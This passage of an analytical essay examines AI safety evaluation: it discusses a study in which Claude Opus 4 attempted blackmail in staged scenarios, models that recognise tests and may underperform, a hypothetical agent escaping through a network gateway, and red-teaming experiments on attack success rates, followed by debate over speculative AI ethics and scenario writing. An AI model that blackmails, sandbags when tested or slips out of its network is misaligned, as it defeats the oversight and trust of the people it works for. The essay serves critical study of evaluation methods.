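Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute objected to this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*, published the following month. They compared it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, when researchers who hoped to find language read too much into a few striking cases. They argued that studies of scheming by AI models often rely on anecdotes, lack clear hypotheses and control conditions, and describe outputs in terms of wishes and intentions. A model's response to a contrived story may show only that it can continue the story, which doesn't establish a disposition, meaning a stable tendency that would also appear in ordinary use.

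Lynch and colleagues had conceded much of this in their report. They had deliberately blocked less harmful options, so that the model almost had to choose between failing and causing harm, and they had placed the important facts unusually close together. They also said they knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. They defended the work by arguing that developers should look for this behaviour before giving agents more access and less supervision, and that current safety training had failed to prevent it even in models with harmless goals.

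That defence works for a claim about what can happen. A single clear case refutes the idea that safety training always prevents blackmail, and the versions without a threat or conflict address part of the complaint about missing controls. The 96% rate is much less useful as a forecast, because the study contains no evidence on how often a comparable situation arises. The same rate would mean no attempts at blackmail if the situation never arose, and 96 a year if it arose once in ten million tasks and the model performed a billion tasks a year.

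Evaluators can narrow the gap by changing the scenario and running it again. They could give the model a manager to complain to, hide the affair among thousands of dull messages, or make the shutdown temporary. If the rate stayed high in all these versions, evaluators could reasonably call the behavior a disposition. If it fell sharply when the model had someone to complain to, the finding would apply to a much narrower set of situations, and a company could reduce the risk by giving every agent a way to raise complaints.

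### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A staged evaluation also relies on the model behaving in the test as it would elsewhere. It may not do so if it recognises the test. Lynch and colleagues tested for this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

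The comparison is suggestive, but it isn't an experiment on the effect of belief, because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote. Something else about a run could have affected both what the model concluded and how it acted. What a model writes about its situation may also poorly reflect the processing that produced its actions.

Models can often recognise tests from the text alone. Needham and colleagues showed this in 2025 by giving models transcripts from evaluations and from real use. Shown one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more like a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, said it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that this had made testing before release less reliable.

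The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises the test. Suppose evaluators test an agent on the open gateway from the opening story, using a sealed copy of the network. The agent goes through the gateway in 10% of the runs it treats as real and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the evaluators will see it go through in 0.2 × 10% = 2% of runs. In real use, with no test to recognise, the rate would be 10%. More test runs would make the 2% estimate more precise without correcting the error.

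A test can also make a model's behaviour look worse than it would be in real use. A model that recognises a scenario as a drama about blackmail may produce the ending such dramas usually have, but behave better when real people are involved. Evaluators therefore can't simply assume that real conduct is worse than the test result. Success on a capability test is easier to interpret, because a model that solves a hard task has shown that it can, whether or not it believed the situation was real. A poor score is less clear, because the model may have held back.

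The EU Code addresses both problems. Its definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming, and companies must use state-of-the-art methods to minimise that risk. They must also show that their results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test, for example by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. This documentation helps readers judge the results, but it can't show which differences the model noticed.

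Evaluators can make the test more realistic by using real files, ordinary tasks and working software. This can be risky, because the most realistic test environment is one connected to the real world, and in 2026 some tests reached real companies' systems. Evaluators can also compare the test results with records of the model's behavior after release, which the Code requires companies to monitor. If an agent goes through the gateway in 2% of tests but in 10% of comparable cases at work, the company will know that its test was misleading, but only after the agent has gone through real gateways.

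## What red-teaming finds and what it misses

Evaluators choose the situation for a staged evaluation in advance, but a red team searches for situations in which the model misbehaves, so its results depend heavily on where and how hard it searches.

### Models, systems and plans

The company with the escaping agent could commission three different exercises. A red team testing the model would write prompts to persuade the agent to leave its network. A team testing the deployed system would also examine the gateway, the passwords, the traffic monitor and the staff who read its alerts. A team testing the company's plan might not need a computer, because it would ask why the test needs a live network and what happens if the only person who can authorise a shutdown is on a plane.

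A good result in one exercise is weak evidence about the others. An agent that resists every hostile prompt may still go through an open gateway because its task seems to lead there. A network with no way out may also keep an agent from doing harm, even if anyone can talk it into leaving.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that AI developers concentrate on the model and neglect the rest of the system. They want red teams to follow a system from the first proposal to its retirement. The team would begin by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and before the company switches the system off, it would check whether anything still depends on it. This revives red-teaming's older purpose of challenging a plan before anyone commits to it, which a team can't do if it doesn't see the model until it is finished. The argument is sensible, but Majumdar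 and colleagues offer no data on whether broader exercises find more problems. They also concede that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer well to AI, which behaves less predictably than ordinary software.

### Finding a failure and showing safety

Companies and governments use red-teaming both to find failures and to reassure people that a system is safe, but it is much better suited to finding failures. One successful attack proves that a failure exists, whatever the attacker's methods. To prove that a system is safe, a team would have to show that every attack fails, including those it never thought of.

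Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts to get the agent out of its network and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The company can therefore be fairly confident that such attempts succeed less than 1% of the time. But a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 escapes in a million attempts. The calculation also covers only attempts like the team's, and a real attacker could try something else.

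Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or use sets of red-teaming prompts, and 20 of them thought of the work as a search through possible prompts. One said nobody could ever search them all, because they include every combination of text. Nineteen of the 22 also searched only a small part of that space, because they worked on single prompts and replies. This would miss a failure that develops over a long conversation. The interviewees were mostly academics, so companies' own teams may work differently.

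Even when red-teaming finds many flaws and the company fixes them all, many more may remain. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws and another, working separately, finds 30, of which 10 are on both lists. The first team found a third of the second team's flaws, so we can reasonably guess that it found a third of all the flaws. That would make 120 in total, half of which neither team has found. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the same easy ones.

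A red team's failure to find a serious flaw can be good evidence that there isn't one, if the team would probably have found it. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its system has a serious flaw. If its red team detects 80% of such flaws and finds none, the chance falls to 17%. If the team detects only 20% of them, the chance falls to 44%. A company could estimate its team's detection rate by planting flaws in a practice system and counting how many the team finds. Without such an estimate, it is hard to tell whether the team found nothing because the system is sound or because the team missed its flaws.

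### The charge of "security theater"

US President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, mentioned red-teaming eight times. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) investigated what the practice involved by examining 104 research papers and six exercises, five on companies' models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 and one at a hackers' conference. They found no agreement on what a red team should test, who should be in it or what it should report. They concluded that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk "verge[s] on security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much.

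Feffer and colleagues objected that companies and regulators drew more assurance from red-teaming exercises than the results could support. They accepted that companies might be using red-teaming effectively in private, and they found that in all six cases it had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

All six exercises uncovered problems, and none led the developer to withhold the model. The lack of withheld models is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers found their cases by searching public reports and news stories, and a company that abandoned a model after red-teaming would have had little reason to publicise it. The evidence on reporting is stronger, because any reader can check it. Only three of the six reports gave examples of the harmful behaviour, and the developers often described their fixes too vaguely for outsiders to tell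 whether they had worked. Crowdworkers had only 30 to 50 minutes for a task, which led them to keep returning to risks where harmful output was easy to get, and harder ones may have gone untested.

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), four Microsoft researchers point out that red-teaming calms the public, governments and investors, and that companies advertise it when they launch products. The essay doesn't draw on Microsoft's internal information. Confidentiality agreements may prevent employees who do the work from speaking publicly about what they find. Red-teaming can therefore reassure people who have no way to learn its results.

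Majumdar and colleagues argue that an organisation should track each problem red-teaming finds, decide how serious it is, fix it and check that the fix hasn't caused another. Otherwise, they say, red-teaming is only a performance. They also want developers to combine it with ordinary testing and continued monitoring, and to share reports of flaws, because a flaw in one model may exist in others. These steps would make red-teaming more useful for improving a system, but they wouldn't prove that the system is safe, and Majumdar and colleagues don't claim they would.

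### How instructions change the result

Two years after the survey, its lead author returned to one of the design choices it had identified, the instructions given to red teams. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines how far those instructions determine what a red team finds. It first reviews 228 exercises and methods, 38 that relied on people and 190 that were automated, and identifies 13 ways in which they differed. One exercise told people only to make the AI behave badly, while others named a risk and listed its subcategories. Instructions ran from one line to several hundred words. Some defined harm in detail, and others left it undefined. Even exercises that tested the same model for the same harm could give their red-teamers almost entirely different instructions.

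The researchers then ran an experiment with five sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human red-teamers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to a person's autonomy, body or mind) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. For physical harm, the broad version named only physical harm, the intermediate version named loss of life, and the specific version added instructions for making a particular poison. The same language model generated 100 attacks from each set, and the researchers used them on five models with openly available weights, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

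Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if the score was 6 or more. Some responses were unusable, which left 20,812 scored responses. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Harm | Broad description | Intermediate | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| To autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
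| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Overall, the broadest and the most specific descriptions led to more successes than the intermediate ones. But only psychological harm showed a rise from the intermediate descriptions to the most specific. For the other two kinds of harm, more detail meant fewer successes. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm makes well-guarded models refuse, and that a narrow target can leave the attacker with fewer things to try.

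Success rates varied similarly with the length of the instructions. Attacks succeeded 18.0% of the time with short instructions, 14.9% with medium ones and 19.2% with long ones. They succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. When the instructions defined the harm, the rate was 15.1%, compared with 18.7% when they didn't. The researchers suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, whereas a definition draws a boundary and may prompt a refusal.

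The results for examples and definitions are less secure than those for the level of detail. The researchers varied the level of detail within every original text, but they left the examples and definitions in the five texts unchanged. Any other difference between those texts could therefore explain the results for examples and definitions, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge. The finding on detail has a weakness too, because the specific version for each kind of harm named just one harm. With a different psychological harm, the rate of 22.7% might have been much lower.

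In the study's statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplies the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change in the model under attack multiplies them by 1.31. These changes would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively. What the red team looks for therefore seems to matter nearly as much as which model it attacks. Both figures are rough because they come from only three kinds of harm and five models. The four properties of the instructions together explained about 6% of the variation in results. The statistical model also treats the 100 attacks from one instruction set as more independent than they probably are, so the smaller differences are less certain than the sample of 20,812 suggests.

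### Coverage as a design decision

Feffer and colleagues conclude that the design of a red-teaming exercise determines its coverage, the range of harms it can reveal. If a company tells its red team to look for physical harm and the team reports no psychological harm, that result reflects the instructions and doesn't show whether the model can cause psychological harm. Even a low count of physical harms may mean that the instructions were poor at producing attacks.

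The conclusion is right, though it follows more from logic and the review of 228 exercises than from the experiment. The experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how wide a range of harms they covered. A broad instruction could have produced the same easy harm many times, as some of the crowdworkers did. To measure coverage directly, the researchers would have to count the different kinds of harm each instruction set uncovered.

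The experiment illustrates why a failed attack proves little. The prompts didn't work when the researchers first sent them to the models. They then used an automated tool that revises a prompt in response to the model's answers, and got the success rates in the table. A team that had stopped after its first attempt could have reported that all five models were safe. When the researchers repeated the work with a more advanced model as the attacker, the success rates were higher but the patterns were the same.

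Nobody knows whether people would respond to these instructions as the attacking model did. The researchers gave the model texts written for humans, who can ask for clarification, get bored, or use their own knowledge. A definition that makes a language model more cautious might help a person notice a harm they would otherwise have overlooked. One model wrote and carried out all the main attacks, and one other model judged them, so a different judge might have produced different rates. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations are no substitute for research with people. The next step is to randomly assign the 45 instruction sets to human red-teamers and see whether the same sets do best.

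### Comparison with other tools

Even a successful attack may reveal little about how much harm would follow. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by researchers at MIT, argues that red-teaming exercises stop as soon as harmful content appears. The red team doesn't find out whether anyone could use the content, and seldom checks what the same person could have done with a search engine. If a model explains how to break into a company's network but a public website explains it equally well, the model's safeguards have failed, but the danger may not have increased.

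Vaccaro and colleagues propose comparing people who use ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Suppose 10% of people can complete a harmless stand-in for the break-in without AI, the AI alone succeeds 18% of the time, and people with the AI succeed 20% of the time. The uplift ratio is 20/10 = 2, so the AI doubles people's success rate. But without the AI-only condition, evaluators would not see that people add only two percentage points to the AI's own success rate, which means an attacker would need hardly any skill.

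The ratio Vaccaro and colleagues use becomes infinite when nobody succeeds without AI. They would treat this as a warning that the model gives people an ability they never had, which deserves the closest scrutiny. But in a small study, the result could easily be due to chance. If 5% of people can do the task unaided, there is a 36% chance that nobody in a group of 20 will succeed.

They also warn against treating a difference that isn't statistically significant as proof of safety. Researchers should decide beforehand how large an increase would matter, then show that the data rule it out. By that standard, Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial rules out a fivefold increase, the example Vaccaro and colleagues give, but not a doubling.

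The missing comparison matters most when the harm depends on what a person does with the model's help, and much less when the output is itself the harm. If a chatbot urges a distressed user to hurt himself, or an agent copies a real firm's customer files, the red team doesn't need to know whether a search engine could have done the same.

### What a red-teaming report has to disclose

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues proposed that every report should at least state what resources the exercise used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what the developer did about the findings, and how else the developer had evaluated the system. The later work shows that readers also need the instructions and, for harms that depend on a human user, a comparison with other tools.

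"Outside experts red-teamed the agent and found no serious problems" tells a reader almost nothing. An invented report on the same exercise could be much more informative:

Six security specialists spent two weeks attacking version 3 of the agent on a copy of our test network, with the traffic monitor switched off. We asked them to make the agent contact any outside server and gave them no examples. They made 900 attempts, and 14 succeeded, all through one gateway. Each contact appeared in the network logs. After we closed the gateway, the team made 300 new attempts, and all of them failed. Nobody tried stolen passwords or tasks lasting more than a day.

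This report shows that the company tested the agent without its monitor, which might have stopped the 14 successful attempts in normal use. The 300 later failures are evidence only about attempts of the same kind. The last sentence may be the most useful to a customer whose agents work for days at a time, because it identifies a risk that the exercise did not address.

Companies have good reason to withhold some details, since exact prompts can help attackers. Feffer and colleagues suggest in their 2026 study that a company can instead describe its instructions using the 13 characteristics from their review, such as length, the harms named and whether there were examples. Costs are much safer to publish, and an outside group would need them to judge whether it could afford to run the test, but none of the six exercises in the 2024 survey disclosed them in full.

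## Who imagines the harms and where attention goes

A red team mostly finds the kinds of harm its instructions name, and somebody has to choose those harms before the team starts. The choice matters because time spent imagining one disaster can't be spent on another. In *If and Then*, the philosopher of science Nordmann (2007) accused ethicists of misdirecting their attention. He was writing about hopes that nanotechnology would enhance human bodies and minds, but his argument applies to any imagined harm, and he aimed part of it at an essay about AI.

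### Nordmann's argument

Nordmann objects to a pattern he calls "if and then". For example, if scientists can one day connect brains directly to machines, then the machines could read people's minds, so lawyers should start protecting our thoughts. The sentence begins with a guess and ends with work for lawyers. His argument has four premises:

1. Speculative ethicists begin with a technology that might exist one day and move on to a consequence that demands attention now.
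2. Along the way they drop the "if", and treat the technology as certain to arrive without checking whether anyone could build it.
3. People have a limited amount of ethical concern to give, so an improbable technology takes concern away from something else.
4. Technologies that exist already, or nearly exist, raise serious questions that need this concern.

He concludes that ethicists should stop debating improbable futures and ask why anyone should accept the promises researchers are making today.

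Nordmann illustrates the second premise with the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. These devices could transmit 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40, or about five letters, four years later. According to the minutes, they might match the speed of speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Readers could take this as a promise without anyone at the workshop claiming that progress would continue at that rate. For the fourth premise, he points to deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes in the brain relieve tremors or severe depression at the flick of a switch. Doctors were already altering patients' moods this way while others debated machines that read thoughts.

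The second premise describes a real error, confusing the plausible with the probable, which also spoils many arguments about AI harm. The third is less secure, because Nordmann doesn't measure how much concern there is or where it goes. An alarming story could bring in people and money that would never have gone to deep brain stimulation. The premise is close to true inside an agency with ten planners and a fixed budget, but much less obviously true of a whole society.

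Nordmann allows some thinking about the future. He approves of the response to climate change because governments first made sure that the trend was real or at least highly plausible. He also does not object to philosophers' far-fetched thought experiments, as long as nobody mistakes them for foresight.

### The replies

Rebecca Roache argued in 2008 that ethical debate should not be confined to current technology, as de Jong recounts in *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025). If ethicists can discuss only what exists or is very likely, scientists get no ethical guidance about where their research might lead. On this view, the good that comes from thinking about a case matters more than how speculative the case is.

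Waiting also has a drawback, known as the Collingridge dilemma: people can change a technology early in its life, before they know what it will do, but by the time they know, so much depends on it that they can hardly change it. De Jong gives the example of a large quantum computer, which could break the security that protects today's communications. Making the computer's design adaptable would not remove the danger, so people have to prepare before the computer exists.

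Other replies concern what speculation is for. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* suggests that it can reveal values people would otherwise overlook, reframe a problem, and raise new questions. Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, accepts speculation if those who speculate are clear about what they know, but he classes it as exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics. A hospital deciding whether to buy a machine needs applied ethics, which, in Grunwald's view, speculation about the machine's distant successors can't provide.

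Nordmann's critics also say he attacks only one way of using the future. Urueña López (2022), in *Anticipation and modal power*, distinguishes visions that close down the paths a technology could take from exercises that open up alternatives. De Jong draws on his work and Roache's to contrast prediction with three other modes of anticipation: strategic, explorative and critical-hermeneutic. Suppose a company says that AI agents will run most power grids by 2032. Someone in the predictive mode asks how likely that is. Someone in the strategic mode treats it as an outcome to reach or avoid and plans backwards from it. Someone in the explorative mode describes several possible futures, including some in which people still run the grids. Someone in the critical-hermeneutic mode examines the claim itself, asking who makes it, what it assumes and who would profit if people believed it.

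The distinction between exploring futures and predicting them answers much of the objection. An official who compares four futures still treats each as hypothetical, and Nordmann recommends examining today's visions critically, though he doesn't call this anticipation. But the distinction doesn't answer the premise that attention is scarce, because exploring takes up attention just as predicting does. People can also slip from exploring to predicting, as readers did when they took *The Limits to Growth* for a forecast.

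De Jong proposes that ethicists choose their method by how mature a technology is. While it is still mostly a promise, they should study the meaning people give it, and as it takes shape they can examine its likely effects. This rule is sensible for a single invention, but AI is harder to place because it is at several stages at once. Millions of people use chatbots, companies are still learning what their agents will do, and nobody has built a superintelligence.

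### How far large stakes justify attention

De Jong accepts one important exception to her caution. Citing a 2024 work by Price, she says that even unlikely cases may deserve serious attention if the technology's effects could be vast.

Attention to a harm is useful only if it changes something, so the harm with the most expected deaths doesn't always deserve the most attention. Suppose a technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, while an existing one will certainly kill 200. The expected number of deaths is 1,000 for the first and 200 for the second. If a year's work on the existing technology would save half of its victims, it would save 100 people. If the same work on the imagined catastrophe would cut its probability by only a hundredth, it would save 10 people on average. The year would then be better spent on the existing technology.

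Different figures could easily reverse the conclusion. If planners could halve the chance of the catastrophe by requiring an off switch before anyone builds the machine, the year's work would save 500 people on average. Large stakes are therefore a good reason to find out whether early work would help, but they don't show that it would. They also can't justify working on a scenario if nobody will give a minimum probability for it, because a writer can make any invented disaster a thousand times larger just by changing a number.

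### The dispute over advanced AI

In a 2006 essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that anyone who describes the world of 2050 without human-level AI "is making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and concluded that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann quotes the passage as an example of reversing the burden of proof. People who want others to worry about something normally have to provide evidence for it, but Bostrom, he says, treats uncertainty about whether human-level AI is impossible as enough reason to take it seriously. Nordmann says this infers equal probability from a lack of certainty, and compares it to demanding that schools teach creationism because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution.

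The criticism is partly fair. The quoted passage gives no evidence that human-level AI is likely, and the same wording would support considering almost anything. But Bostrom asks people only to consider a possibility, which requires much less evidence than believing in it. How much evidence an advocate needs depends on the request. Proposing a law that closes laboratories requires far more evidence than asking for an hour of a committee's time.

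Later events have favoured Bostrom's view that the subject was worth considering. Nordmann called human-level AI "incredible", but in 2023 AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people, which is within Bostrom's 50 years. Another of Nordmann's examples of "if and then" was the proposal that criminal law should hold machines responsible if they come to act more on their own. That condition has largely been met, though punishing a machine may still be a poor idea.

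Scenarios of advanced AI may even pass Nordmann's own test. He says one sign of a reasonable extrapolation is that it supports research someone is already funding, and some AI companies are aiming for a superintelligence that people control. A critic using his method could therefore ask what problem the companies' vision is meant to solve, who agreed to the risk, and whether describing superintelligence as imminent helps the companies attract investors. The critic wouldn't need to decide when a superintelligence will arrive.

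Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments need a plan for a rogue superintelligence because so much is at stake, while Alvarado Garcia and colleagues complain that red-teamers focus too much on hostile attackers. Both can be right, since a government may need such a plan and still be wrong to assign the work to the only team that checks how welfare offices use AI.

The objection is strongest against discussions that skip the conditions on which a harm depends. For example, a conference could discuss how to share the profits of a superintelligence without asking what the machine would need or who would own it. The objection is weaker against a scenario that states each step leading to the harm, because critics can check something about each step in the present, such as whether the test network has an open gateway.

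### When a scenario changes the future it describes

A scenario is reflexive if publishing it changes the events it describes. A story about a chip shortage might lead companies to hoard chips and so cause the shortage, while a story about agents escaping through open gateways might lead companies to close them. De Jong cites other scholars who describe a loop in which how people picture the future influences what it becomes. Urueña López's idea that a vision can close down alternatives suggests one way this could happen, since money and talent spent on one path are unavailable for others.

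Moore's law, which concerns the computer chips AI depends on, is a clear example. It began as an observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling at a steady rate. Nordmann points out that the industry used it as a roadmap and so helped to make it true for some decades. Companies that expected their suppliers and rivals to keep pace had a reason to keep pace themselves. But Nordmann mentions it only briefly and doesn't estimate how fast chips would have improved without the roadmap.

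There is better evidence that people use AI scenarios than that the scenarios change what happens. Imagined events have already influenced how the British health department reviews its strategies and, according to Curi, how AI companies prepare to face Congress. Under the EU Code, they also determine how hard a company must test its models. None of this shows that a strategy, a law or a model turned out differently as a result.

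The effects of scenarios on rivalry between countries are even more conjectural. A story in which China steals an American company's model, as in *AI 2027*, might persuade American officials to race harder, or persuade both governments to negotiate. In RAND's crisis games, who the villain was clearly affected what players recommended, but readers of a published story may not respond the same way. Good evidence would be a dated government document that records a change in policy and gives the scenario as a reason, or an experiment in which randomly chosen officials read different versions.

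Warnings are also hard to score because people may act on them. Suppose a report gives each of ten companies a 30% chance of a break-out by one of its agents within a year. If the companies ignore the report and the risks are independent, the chance of a year with no break-outs is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If they all respond by sealing their networks, cutting the risk to 3% each, the chance is 0.97^10, or about 74%. A year without break-outs would therefore be strong evidence against the report if the companies ignored it, but almost none if they acted on it. Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating the condition, as in "30% if the company leaves its network as it is". Critics can then check which companies met the condition before deciding that the warning was wrong.

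An author who expects to influence events might also exaggerate on purpose, reasoning that a frightening story will lead people to prevent the harm it describes. That could work once, but readers who later discover the exaggeration will have good reason to discount the next warning, even a sound one.

### The charge that a few people choose the futures

If published scenarios influence what people do, it matters who writes them. De Jong distinguishes "impact-makers", who have the power to shape a vision and the path of a technology, from "impact-takers", who lack that power but will probably experience the results. An AI company's staff usually belong to the first group, and a translator who loses work to AI belongs to the second.

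The membership of expert groups partly supports the charge. Analysts outnumbered officials in RAND's first published games, and one person worked on three of the best-known sets of AI scenarios. Expertise doesn't guarantee balance either. *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) cites research in which AI developers were too optimistic about their own systems, even ones that performed comparatively badly. A developer may also know how a chatbot works without foreseeing how it will affect a lonely teenager.

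In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) provide figures for one academic field on who takes part in scenario work. They searched the library of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society of computer scientists, for papers published between January 2015 and January 2025 that used stories to explore a technology's future. Of 555 records, 59 papers met their criteria. The number of these papers rose from an average of two a year in 2015–2020 to 15 in 2024. AI was the main subject of 21 papers, all but one of them from 2022 or later.

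The researchers sorted the papers by main purpose:

| Purpose of the scenarios | Papers |
|---|---|
| Learning what users and other affected people need and value | 22 |
| Helping marginalised groups imagine the technology they want | 12 |
| Prompting ethical reflection | 10 |
| Anticipating threats and risks | 10 |
| Exploring reactions to a novel technology | 5 |

Computing researchers therefore use scenarios mainly to learn about people, and anticipate danger in only a sixth of the papers. The list doesn't include checking old scenarios against later events. Barnett and colleagues observe that the threat papers followed the "hot topic" of their year. One in 2019 dealt with internet-connected devices in the home, three in 2022 and 2023 with virtual and augmented reality, and four in 2024 with AI. This is some evidence for Nordmann's worry about attention, though these researchers were following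 existing technologies rather than distant ones.

Of the 59 papers, 56 involved people other than the researchers. In 21 of these, participants only ranked, rated or commented on what they were shown, and experts alone had written the scenarios in 19 of those 21. In another 13, participants could change what the researchers had drafted. In the remaining 22, participants helped create the work or, at the highest level of involvement, had at least equal control of it.

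The review covers only full-length English papers from one publisher's library, so it offers little evidence about governments or companies. Its authors also promote scenario writing, and their own chatbot study is one of the 59 it covers. Even so, the counts show that participants in a project described as participatory may not have chosen which futures to discuss.

### Asking the public to write the stories

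Kieslich and colleagues tried to give members of the public more of that choice in their European study of generative AI and the news. They recruited 52 news consumers, 52 technology developers and 52 content creators, and their results come from 119 of these participants. Each person wrote a story of about 300 words set in the society where they lived, with characters who had motives and events that led to some harm. The main character had to belong to the writer's group. The writers first read a short account of what generative AI can and can't do, but the researchers gave them no list of harms to choose from.

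The researchers then read the stories and grouped the harms into 50 types under ten themes: autonomy, education, labour, legal rights, media quality, politics, security, social cohesion, trustworthiness and well-being. For example, sensationalism falls under media quality and polarisation under social cohesion. The survey was about the news, but a company that looked only for false articles would miss most of these harms.

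In the American study, the same three researchers asked 106 people to write stories about personal chatbots. They could describe good or bad effects, and then had to explain why those effects mattered to them. Each story had to be at least 1,000 characters, and the survey blocked pasting to discourage people from having ChatGPT write it. The stories described a wide range of desirable and undesirable effects on individuals and society. The effects people described varied with their backgrounds and attitudes to AI. The researchers also kept effects that only a few people mentioned, because a harm that is rare in the sample may be common in a group that few of the writers belong to.

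Both studies measured what people imagine when asked. If forty writers mention job losses and two mention blackmail, that doesn't make job losses twenty times as likely. The writers may also have borrowed plots from the news or from the background material, which in both studies mentioned bias and inaccuracy. And the researchers still chose the technology, set the rules for a good story and sorted the results.

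The people most exposed to AI's harms may also be missing. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos cite surveys which found that these groups, such as people on low incomes, are the most likely not to engage with AI at all. A paid online survey reaches more kinds of people than a workshop in Washington does, but it probably doesn't reach many people in these groups.

### Rewriting a story with a law in force

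Writing stories by hand is slow, and a government may want to compare several rules. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had the language model GPT-4 write the stories. For each of the 50 types of harm from the European study, it wrote three stories set in the United States in 2029. The researchers then gave it Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and asked it to rewrite each story with that law in force. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI or with certain AI-made content.

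This produced 150 pairs. The researchers checked whether the stories represented the intended harms, and removed 33 pairs covering 11 of the 50 types. Then 234 people read original and rewritten stories and rated them for severity, plausibility, magnitude, and how much the harm fell on vulnerable groups. Under this method, the law counts as effective against a harm if readers judge that harm much less severe in the rewritten version.

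Readers found most of the stories plausible. By their ratings, the transparency law reduced harms to labour and well-being but did little for social cohesion or security. The security result makes sense, since a criminal who makes a fake video won't label it. The labour result is more surprising, because telling readers that a machine wrote an article doesn't obviously save the journalist's job. GPT-4 may have invented a helpful effect when it rewrote those stories.

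The method's main weakness is that the model had already decided what the law would achieve when readers judged how bad the harm was in each story. A model that tends to write happy endings after the words "a law was passed" would make any law look effective. One check would be to have the model rewrite the same stories with an irrelevant law, such as a parking rule, and see whether the ratings also improve. Another would be to ask experts on media law to write some of the story pairs.

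Barnett and colleagues reasonably present the method as a cheap first step before experiments or pilot schemes. If a rule seems useless against fraud even in a story written to include it, an official has good reason to look at the rule again. But a story in which a rule reduces unemployment doesn't justify telling a minister that it will.

### Harms that language models think of

Before using the 50 types, the same researchers gave GPT-4 only the ten broad themes and asked for ten stories on each. Trustworthiness was the only theme for which its stories covered every type of harm that the European writers had described. For the other themes, the stories kept repeating one or two types. Nine of the ten stories about well-being involved mental harm, two involved addiction, two involved a damaged reputation, and none involved physical injury. A team that relied on those ten stories would have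 had no reason to consider injuries such as those caused by a false news report that sends people towards a fire.

Giving GPT-4 all 50 types produced a much wider set of stories, but people had already made that list. The test measured how well GPT-4 covered it, and couldn't show whether any of the stories described a real harm that nobody in the European study had mentioned. GPT-4 is also old by 2026 standards, and a newer model might produce more variety.

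Other tools keep a person in charge. Kieslich and colleagues describe AHA!, by Buçinca and others, in which the user describes how an AI system will be deployed and what could go wrong, and the tool then helps map who might be affected and how. The computing review found only two papers out of 59 in which language models had written the scenarios. It also quotes a participant in a 2024 project by Ehsan and colleagues as saying that a scenario-based method for foreseeing AI harms was far more specific than the ethics tools clients had complained about. Such praise is evidence that people like a tool, which matters if the alternative is a checklist nobody reads, but not that the harms will happen.

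A more varied list of harms does not necessarily anticipate more of the harms that occur. Suppose 20 new kinds of AI harm occur by 2031. One tool listed 100 kinds in advance and another listed 20, and each list included 8 of the kinds that occurred. Both anticipated 40% of what happened. The longer list looks more imaginative, but 92 of its entries were false alarms, compared with 12 on the shorter one. The longer list could still be better if its extra entries took little effort to check, or if the 8 harms it caught were the worst of the 20.

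Researchers could measure this by publishing a dated list of predicted harms, waiting, and asking people who hadn't seen the list to describe the harms that occurred. Other people would then match the descriptions to the predictions. The researchers would have to decide how close a match must be, since "mental harm" will come true somewhere every year, while "a chatbot persuades a patient to stop taking insulin" might not. If a language model made the predictions, its training data would also have to end before the harms occurred, because a model trained on news reports of an event may only be repeating them.

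Some of the material for such a test already exists. The European participants wrote stories in 2023 set five years ahead, and GPT-4's stories were set in 2029. Starting in 2028, researchers could begin comparing both sets with recorded harms to see whether the public or GPT-4 anticipated more of them.

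## What the incidents of 2026 show about anticipation

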